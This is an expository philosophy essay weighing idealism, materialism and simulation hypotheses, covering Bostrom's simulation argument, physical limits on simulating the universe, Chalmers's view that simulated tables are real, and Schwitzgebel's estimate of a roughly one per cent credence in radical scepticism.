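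He is right that the woman can be more certain of feeling heat than of any theory about its source, but this certainty is compatible with both views. Materialists agree that she feels heat, and idealists go beyond her experience when they say that the fire, the stars and the inside of the earth are mental. She is no more directly acquainted with a cosmic mind than with matter. If she has a credence of 0.9 that something exists outside her own mind, she cannot use her certainty about her own experience to decide how to divide that 0.9 between mind and matter.

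Kastrup could reply that a cosmic mind is more of something we already know exists, whereas matter is a new kind of thing, and that someone who finds tracks in the snow should suspect a fox before an unknown species. This is a reason to give idealism some advantage in its prior, but two considerations weaken it. Every known mind belongs to a creature with a body, so a cosmic mind is not a very familiar kind of thing. Materialists also believe in only one kind of thing, because they think experience is physical. Kastrup rejects this because he thinks the hard problem is insoluble, so his parsimony argument works against materialism only if his argument about consciousness does too.

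Kastrup's case also rests partly on a definition. He counts concreteness as a quality of experience, like vividness, and infers that anything outside mind must be abstract. Materialists instead call a stone concrete because it has a location and can break a window, and Kastrup's definition does not show that the stone needs a mind for either.

Kodaj makes a related argument from physics. If a mirror is about 150,000 kilometres away, a flash of light sent to it returns after one second. The light might take half a second each way, or a quarter of a second going and three quarters coming back. To measure the two times separately, physicists would need a synchronised clock at the mirror, and the usual way of synchronising it assumes that light takes equally long in both directions. Kodaj thinks realists about space and time have to posit a fact about the two times that nobody can discover. For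 an idealist, the choice between the possible times is only a matter of what makes experience easiest to predict.

However, a realist can deny that space-time contains the extra fact, just as defenders of neo-Newtonian space-time deny that there is an absolute velocity. Kodaj recounts that a colleague once described to Albert Einstein a view on which reality consists of mental events. Einstein said that it would solve many problems, but added, "Unfortunately, it is a fairy tale." He objected that, under such a theory, it would make no sense to say that two observers were talking about the same event.

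### Whether the world is as it appears

Yetter-Chappell gives a different reason for taking idealism seriously. Snow looks white and fire feels hot, but physics describes only reflected wavelengths and moving molecules. She argues that if materialism is true, the colours and warmth people seem to find in things are not really there, whereas in the tapestry they are. Perception also brings parts of the tapestry into a person's mind, so on her view someone who perceives a fire is in direct contact with the fire itself.

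Yetter-Chappell accepts that there are possible materialist worlds whose inhabitants have exactly our experiences, so she does not claim that any observation favours idealism. She asks which world someone with no prior commitments would expect to live in, one that is as it seems or one that is nothing like how it seems. She compares philosophical positions to puzzle pieces. People who have already placed the "materialism" piece find it natural that the world is not as it appears, but she thinks they should compare the finished puzzles, which are whole sets of positions.

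This is an argument about priors. It has some force if people should trust appearances when they have no reason for doubt. But her theory preserves some appearances by giving up others, since most people would say that a fire does not seem to be made of experiences and that a daffodil does not seem to be purple as well as yellow. She acknowledges that critics may find it extravagant to posit so many experiences. She does not offer the theory as an answer to scepticism, because someone hallucinating can have an experience just like that of someone seeing a daffodil. According to *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021), she had only about 30 per cent credence in idealism.

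### Van Fraassen on what materialists believe

All these comparisons assume that materialism is a claim that could be true or false. Van Fraassen (1995) doubts this in *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness*. Descartes thought that matter was whatever takes up space. Newton then introduced forces, which are not made of particles, and later physicists introduced fields. Materialists accepted both as material. When physicists gave up the ether, materialists still considered the electromagnetic field material.

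Van Fraassen thinks this leaves materialists with a dilemma. If they tie their view to present physics, it will probably turn out to be false, as earlier versions did. If they tie it to whatever physicists eventually conclude, they do not know what they believe. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defined materialism as the theory that nothing exists beyond the entities of physics, including future and better physics. Van Fraassen points out that if physicists keep replacing their theories forever, and each new theory rules out the entities of the last one, Smart's definition implies that nothing exists.

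Tying materialism to psychology does not help. Materialists would not give up their view if brain states could predict people's decisions only with a certain probability, just as they did not give it up when physicists found that they could not predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Van Fraassen concludes that materialism is an attitude, or a group of attitudes, that includes deferring to science about what exists and tending to think that current science is nearly complete. This would explain why materialism survives every change in physics.

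Van Fraassen also thinks that metaphysical claims make no difference to scientific work. If a scientist wrote "Matter is all there is" on the first page of his notebook, the sentence would play no part in his results, and neither would its opposite. Unlike Carnap, who thought his two geographers' philosophical claims were meaningless, van Fraassen is diagnosing what materialists are doing when they make theirs.

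If van Fraassen is right that materialism is not a definite claim, it is a mistake to ask how probable experience is given materialism. He makes the same objection to an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which uses the probability of certain events given naturalism. Van Fraassen thinks naturalism is probably not a definite claim either, in which case nothing has a probability given naturalism.

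A materialist might answer by defining materialism as the view that nothing mental is fundamental, whatever else physicists discover. This would explain why earlier materialists accepted fields so easily, since nobody had to suppose that a field could think or feel. It would also make materialism falsifiable, because a physics with basic laws about pain would refute it. The definition is too broad in one respect, since neutral monists could accept it too. But it clearly conflicts with idealism, so a person can divide her credence between materialism and idealism.

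Van Fraassen may still be right about why many people are materialists. But deferring to science is not a reason to prefer materialism to every form of idealism, since Yetter-Chappell also accepts what physicists say about the structure of molecules and atoms.

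## Comparing simulation hypotheses with the real-world hypothesis

Someone who thinks the world is a simulation can, like an idealist, accept everything physicists have discovered about atoms and stars. She adds that a computer in another world produces it all. Some versions of this hypothesis imply that the computer leaves traces people could find, while others imply that no observation could distinguish a simulated world from an unsimulated one.

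### Looking for flaws

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews possible signs of alien technology, including signs that our universe is a product of it. A simulated universe might show the limits of a finite grid, rounding errors in how physical laws operate, or shortcuts that save computing power and appear to us as quantum phenomena.

Physicists already simulate the particles inside atomic nuclei on a grid of points in space and time. In *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (2014), Beane and colleagues consider what people would observe if the whole universe ran on such a grid. In the simplest model of a massless particle on a cubic grid with spacing b, the particle's energy E depends on its momentum p₁, p₂ and p₃ along the three axes:

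E² = (2/b)² × [sin²(p₁b/2) + sin²(p₂b/2) + sin²(p₃b/2)]

(In these units, the speed of light and Planck's constant divided by 2π both equal 1.) When the momentum is small, the sine of each angle nearly equals the angle, so E² is nearly p₁² + p₂² + p₃², which doesn't depend on the direction of travel. At a momentum of π/b, the energy is 2/b along an axis but about 2.53/b halfway between two axes. Very energetic particles would therefore reveal the grid's orientation.

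Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles that reach the earth. Beane and colleagues used the energy at which the number of cosmic rays drops sharply to calculate that the spacing of a simulation's cubic grid could be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. The arrival directions of the most energetic rays might also show a pattern that matches the grid.

Finding a grid would be evidence for a simulation only if grids were more probable in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones. In some theories of quantum gravity, space is made of discrete pieces even though no computer is simulating it. Failing to find a grid would be evidence only against simulations that use a coarse one.

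In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) gives a reason not to expect visible flaws in a simulation. If someone inside it was about to use an electron microscope, the people running it could notice and fill in the details just in time. If they made a mistake, they could edit the memory of anyone who noticed, or rerun the last few seconds.

Suppose that half the prior probability of the simulation hypothesis belongs to versions with a 0.8 probability of having shown a flaw by now, and half to versions that never show one. The probability of seeing no flaw in a simulation is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.6. If an unsimulated world is certain to show none, the absence of flaws reduces the odds of a simulation by two fifths. The versions that never show a flaw then account for five sixths of the remaining credence in a simulation, and further searches that find no flaw cannot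 reduce that share.

### Whether any computer could run our universe

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that a simulation would need too much energy. A region's radius R and energy E limit the number of bits N that it can contain, and erasing those bits at temperature T takes a minimum amount of energy:

N ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

energy ≥ N × kT ln 2

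Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. For the earth, the limit on N is about 10⁷⁵. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, erasing that many bits takes about 2.6 × 10⁵² joules. Vazza compares this to the energy released by converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy. The simulators would need that much energy to store the starting state, and about as much again for every step.

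Vazza also considers a coarser simulation, just fine enough to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos detected after passing through the earth. Storing its starting state would take only as much energy as the sun gives out in two minutes. But the program would have to advance in extremely short time steps, and even a black hole computing as fast as physics allows would be far too slow.

These results assume that the simulating world has our physics. Vazza let six physical constants vary at random over 20 orders of magnitude and found many combinations that would make the coarse simulation possible. He thinks nobody can say anything about worlds with entirely different laws. If the characters in the video game Pac-Man were conscious, they could not infer from their maze that our world has gravity or a third dimension. In a commentary on the paper, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation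 Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) reply that Vazza shows only that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one, and that this does not address Bostrom's basic premise.

Vazza also assumes that the program calculates the whole planet at the same resolution. Bostrom thinks it could leave out most of the earth's interior and use nearly all its computation for brains. He assumes 100 billion people who each live 50 years, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per brain per second, or 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations in total (Bostrom's own total is ten times lower). By his estimate, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform these in at most about 15 millionths of a second. Vazza objects that simulating people who share a world and do experiments in it soon requires a very detailed model of the planet. That is a fair point about experiments whose results people can compare, but a program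 that fills in details on demand need not calculate neutrinos that nobody detects.

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue from logic instead. They suppose that a computational theory of quantum gravity would consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving their consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues think that some of these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact state of a black hole, and that only something non-algorithmic can settle them. Any simulation would follow an algorithm, so they conclude that the universe is not a simulation.

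Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down. To exclude a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that computing nature's next state from its current one requires solving an undecidable problem. Even that would exclude only simulators whose computers have the same limits as ours.

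Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that one world can simulate another if a computer could calculate everything measurable in the simulated world, and if the simulating world can contain a computer that runs any program, with as much memory as it needs. The proof does not assume that the simulating world has our physics. Wolpert also argues that no experiment would reveal the simulation to its inhabitants. A world that meets both conditions can simulate itself, including the computer, although the simulation runs more slowly than the original.

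Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets either condition. If Vazza is right, our universe cannot provide enough memory to simulate itself in full. A world with different laws and more energy remains possible, but we cannot tell from Vazza's measurements how probable such a world is.

### A program that runs the laws of physics

Huemer objected that few of the scientists who could give a brain any experience would give it an orderly life. His objection is weaker against a program that calculates the motion of every particle from a few laws. When the woman at the table opens the door, her experience is orderly because the simulated door, light and nerves obey those laws, as they would in an unsimulated world. Nobody has to decide what she will see. The programmers choose the laws only once, and the same laws produce everyone's experiences every day.

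A simulation's programmers still have to choose laws that produce lasting objects, but an unsimulated world might also have had chaotic laws. If one in a thousand possible sets of laws is orderly, and programmers choose among them at random, both hypotheses give orderly experience the same probability. If programmers like orderly worlds, orderly experience is more probable in a simulation. Schwarz asks why we should have any views in advance about what simulators want, or assume that there are any, since random fluctuations of matter might have formed the computer that runs the simulation.

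The simulation hypothesis does add something to physics. Let L be the claim that our world follows the laws and began in the state that physics describes. Both hypotheses imply L. The simulation hypothesis adds an outer world with laws of its own, a computer in that world, and a program that makes L true:

P(simulated and L) = P(outer world with computers) × P(a computer there runs L | outer world)

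Suppose that an outer world with suitable computers is as probable as our physics existing on its own. If the chance that one of those computers ever runs our physics is 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the simulation. A defender of the simulation hypothesis could make it certain that our physics is run by supposing that the outer computer runs every possible program, but she would then have to specify which program contains the woman, and that extra information lowers the hypothesis's prior probability.

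The computation-saving simulations that Bostrom describes are more like the vat. A program that fills in details on demand and edits people's memories needs skilled programmers who want to make the world look ordinary. A program that only runs the laws of physics doesn't need such programmers, but it needs far more computing power.

### Bostrom's count of observers

Bostrom argues that simulated people may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, not that a simulation is the simplest explanation of our experience. His argument concerns ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the mental history of humankind, and posthuman civilisations, which have most of the technology that physics allows. He assumes that a computer reproducing the workings of a brain in enough detail would be conscious.

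Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 civilisations, each with 100 billion people before any civilisation becomes posthuman. One in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations. That leaves one civilisation, which runs a million simulations.

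| | Histories | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Simulated | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁷ |

If there were 100 simulated people for every unsimulated person, about 99 per cent of people would live in simulations. Civilisations that run ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of people like their own ancestors, could run an enormous number of them. The simulated fraction of people with experiences like ours will therefore be close to 1 unless very few civilisations become posthuman or very few posthuman civilisations run such simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

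To get from the fraction to a credence, he uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes it as

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

In words, if you know that a fraction x of people with human experiences live in simulations, and have no information about whether your own experiences are more likely to be simulated than other people's, your credence that you are in a simulation should be x. Bostrom compares this to a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of people carry it, someone who hasn't been tested should have a credence of 0.3 that she carries it, even though no two people have the same experiences. He also points out that if everyone in the example above bet that they were simulated, 99 per cent would win.

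Bostrom's indifference principle is weaker than the rule that treats materialism and idealism as equally probable, because it divides credence among people in a world already described, rather than among theories about what the world is like. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson nevertheless rejects Bostrom's argument. He distinguishes four readings of the principle and finds two of them false. The third does not imply Bostrom's conclusion, and the fourth implies it only with a further assumption that he thinks we have no reason to accept.

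Bostrom suggested dividing credence roughly evenly among his three possibilities, which gives about one third to being in a simulation. Someone who is only 50 per cent confident that simulated people could be conscious would halve this, because she knows that she is conscious.

Counting people can give a reason to favour a hypothesis that experience cannot test. "I am in a simulation" and "I am not" may be empirically equivalent, yet in the example the odds between them are 100 to 1 because of the numbers of people in each situation. Observations can still change a person's credence by changing her estimate of those numbers. For instance, Bostrom thinks that if people began running many ancestor-simulations themselves, they would have to conclude that they were probably in a simulation.

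### An argument that undermines its own evidence

Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on physics and engineering in the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, the computers people have studied are simulated too, and they may be poor evidence about the computers outside it. Birch objects that the argument requires selective scepticism, because to accept it the woman must trust her evidence about what computers can do while doubting her evidence that she was born on an unsimulated earth.

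Bostrom has replied that the argument holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the conclusion is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable, and it leads to his three possibilities. But someone who assumes that she is not in a simulation cannot conclude from that assumption that she probably is.

The objection does not restore her original confidence either. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) imagines a person who knows the outside world only through video feeds. If the feeds show evidence that they are unreliable, that person should trust them less, even though the evidence itself came from a feed. Likewise, a woman who believes that unsimulated people will create billions of simulated people much like her has a reason to doubt that she is one of the unsimulated few, even if she cannot be sure what else to believe.

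The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom's version has another problem. Suppose the woman's table has a long scratch, and she expects that no future simulation will reproduce it. In her picture of the world, the only person who sees that scratch is unsimulated. She can therefore tell which person she is as easily as a human could in a world where all the simulated people were squids. Yet it seems absurd to treat a scratch as proof that she is not in a simulation.

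Carlsmith therefore restates the argument in terms of priors. Before observing anything, the woman considers a world with one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones. A table with exactly this scratch will appear in one of the ten. Nothing about the scratch makes it likelier to appear in the original, so she should give each of the ten possibilities the same prior. When she sees the scratch, it fits all ten possibilities equally well, so her credence that she is in a simulation should be nine times her credence that she is in the original. Carlsmith calls these ten possible worlds structurally similar because they differ only in which people occupy which place.

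This version explains why she should doubt her unsimulated birth while still taking simulations seriously, but it only fixes a ratio. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.3 that she is unsimulated and that her descendants will run 1,000 ancestor-simulations. She had not considered being in one. Either of the last two rows below now gives her roughly the required ratio of 1,000 to 1:

| | Unsimulated, with 1,000 simulations to come | In one of 1,000 simulations | Unsimulated, with no simulations ever |
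|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| One revision | 0.0003 | 0.2997 | 0.7 |
| Another revision | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The argument allows her to conclude either that she is quite likely to be simulated or that simulations of people like her will almost certainly never exist.

Carlsmith also thinks the argument proves more than most people expect. Even if humans planned to simulate only squids, the woman could still be in a simulation run by another species that chose to simulate humans. He sees no strong reason to think humans are more likely to be the simulators than the simulated. But it is not always clear which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar priors.

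Another problem is that a large enough number of simulations can outweigh a very low prior. Suppose all the evidence suggests that simulations are impossible. A world in which advanced beings run a trillion simulations of a planet with this evidence might have a prior a million times lower than a world with just one such planet and no simulations. If each planet counts as a separate opportunity for the woman's experiences to occur, she should still think it a million times more probable that she is simulated. Carlsmith takes this as a reason for caution. The result depends on favouring worlds with more people, as the self-indication assumption does. Bostrom's indifference principle alone does not produce it, because that principle compares people within one world.

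### Whether a simulated table is real

Chalmers argues that if the woman is in a perfect simulation, she is still right about her table. It exists, supports her cup and stays put when she leaves the room. It consists of atoms, and the atoms consist of computation. He thinks this would be a surprising discovery about what lies beneath physics, like the discovery that solid tables are mostly empty space. Schwitzgebel notes that Chalmers compares his view to Berkeley's.

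His argument relies on structuralism about physical objects, the view that something is an electron or a table because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects, including its effects on people's experience. If something in the computer affects everything else in the simulation just as physicists say mass does, it is mass. When a simulated ball breaks a simulated window, the process that makes up the ball really changes the process that makes up the window. So a perfect simulation contains everything needed for the claims of physics to be true, and if those are true, so are ordinary claims about balls and windows.

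If Chalmers is right, the hypothesis that we are in a perfect simulation is a version of the real-world hypothesis. It would then conflict with the claim that nothing produces our physics, but not with the claim that there is a table in the room. Like realist idealism, it would be compatible with ordinary beliefs being mostly true, so arguments that they are cannot count against it.

Vogel's distinction between locations and pseudo-locations leads to an objection. The woman believes that her table is rectangular and that its legs are underneath it. In the computer, the numbers that describe the legs may be on a different chip from those that describe the top, with nothing underneath anything. Chalmers answers that space is whatever determines which things can touch, block or approach one another. Physicists have already revised ordinary ideas about space, and some think it emerges from something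 that is not spatial. An opponent can insist that we know from experience what being rectangular is, and that stored numbers aren't rectangular. This dispute is partly about what people mean by "rectangular". If they mean a shape that things have independently of what they do, the simulated table lacks it.

Structure can also be too easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to a theory of Russell's by pointing out that any collection with enough members has relations with any structure you like. For example, you can treat any eight pebbles as a family tree by deciding which count as the parents of which. Chalmers can reply that the relations must be causal and must connect with experience in the right way, and that arbitrary relations between pebbles don't meet these conditions.

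Wolpert imagines simulators who run our universe in encrypted form and lose the key. The simulation would still be accurate, but the simulators would see only what looked like random noise. A structuralist can say that a table still exists in this simulation because a fixed code matches the computer's states with states of our world. But she also has to say which codes are allowed, which is hard because a complicated enough code could match the states of almost anything with those of a table.

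Chalmers's reply does not cover every simulation. If someone copied the woman into a computer last night, her word "table" still refers to the wooden things she grew up with, and she is wrong to think there is one in front of her. If the program simulates only how other people behave, her belief that they have feelings is false, and the structure of tables and chairs cannot make it true. If the program leaves out the inside of the earth, many scientific beliefs are false, although her belief about the table may still be true.

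### Schwitzgebel's one per cent

Schwitzgebel accepts that a large, stable simulation might leave most ordinary beliefs true. The woman would be in a radically sceptical scenario only if her simulation were small or unstable. It might, for example, contain only her city or have started a few minutes ago. Someone can therefore share Bostrom's credence of one third that we live in a simulation and have a much lower credence that we live in a sceptical one.

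Schwitzgebel thinks about 1 per cent is reasonable for all radically sceptical scenarios together, and describes the range as 0.1 to 1 per cent, give or take a factor of ten. He reaches it by considering the scenarios that he has some positive reason to take seriously:

- He might be dreaming. He gives this about 0.1 per cent.
- He might be in a small or unstable simulation. He starts from Bostrom's one third, allows for doubts about conscious computers and the indifference principle, and again arrives at about 0.1 per cent.
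- He might be badly wrong about his place in the cosmos, for example because he is a Boltzmann brain or a god's quick trial run. He gives this about 0.1 per cent too.
- He might have overlooked something, so he keeps a little credence in reserve.

His calculation for dreams shows how rough these figures are. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like and, if he is, a 20 per cent chance that he often dreams of experiences like sitting in his office. He multiplies the resulting 4 per cent by 5 per cent, because most such experiences would still occur while he was awake. He then halves the result twice to allow for doubts about the method and about scepticism itself. This gives 0.05 per cent, which he treats as close enough to 0.1 per cent.

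Each factor is a guess, and someone who added two more factors of 10 per cent would get an answer a hundred times lower. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this but sees no good reason to be that much more certain. By contrast, he assigns a probability of less than 0.0001 per cent to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because he sees no evidence for it.

Schwitzgebel thinks that even a 1 per cent credence in sceptical scenarios should slightly affect how a person lives, though some philosophers say scepticism makes no difference. His example is a choice he faced in his garden between weeding and reading a book by Jorge Luis Borges, to which he assigns invented values. Reading is worth 2 at once and 1 later, while weeding is worth −1 at once and 4 later, so each comes to 3. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a sceptical scenario, and half of those scenarios have no future, the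 expected later benefits fall by 0.5 per cent. Reading is then worth 2.995 and weeding 2.980, and he read the book.

On another occasion, while walking across an empty campus and thinking about dreams, he jumped to see whether he could fly. He put the chance that he was dreaming at 0.3 per cent, and his chance of flying if he was dreaming at one half. He valued the pleasure of flying at 100 and an awkward hop while awake at −0.1. This gave the jump an expected value of about 0.05, slightly better than walking on. He did not fly, and he accepts that such a jump would usually not be worth making.

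A possibility can give us no reason to act differently even when we think it much more likely than a danger that worries us. As his plane descended through fog, Schwitzgebel put the risk of a crash at about one in a million and the chance that he was in a short-lived simulation at about one in a thousand. But the simulation didn't affect what he should do, because he could do nothing about it.

If tiny chances count, it seems that a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of an enormous reward could determine every decision. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel gives three reasons to resist this conclusion. For every unlikely god who rewards weeding, he can imagine another who punishes it. The value of pleasure may not grow in proportion to the number of years it lasts. And he thinks it can be reasonable to turn down an extremely remote chance of gain when taking it means an almost certain loss.

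Schwitzgebel's doubts about whether other people exist do little to justify selfishness, although such doubts seemed to justify it for Ava. He is not an average utilitarian, so a credence of 99.8 per cent in another person's existence reduces the value of helping her by only 0.2 per cent. He is slightly less confident that the future will arrive, with a credence of 99.5 per cent. A benefit to himself in ten years is therefore worth 0.995 of its usual value, while the same benefit to a friend today is worth 0.998. If he were undecided between advancing his career and being kind to someone now, his doubts would give him a slight reason to be kind.
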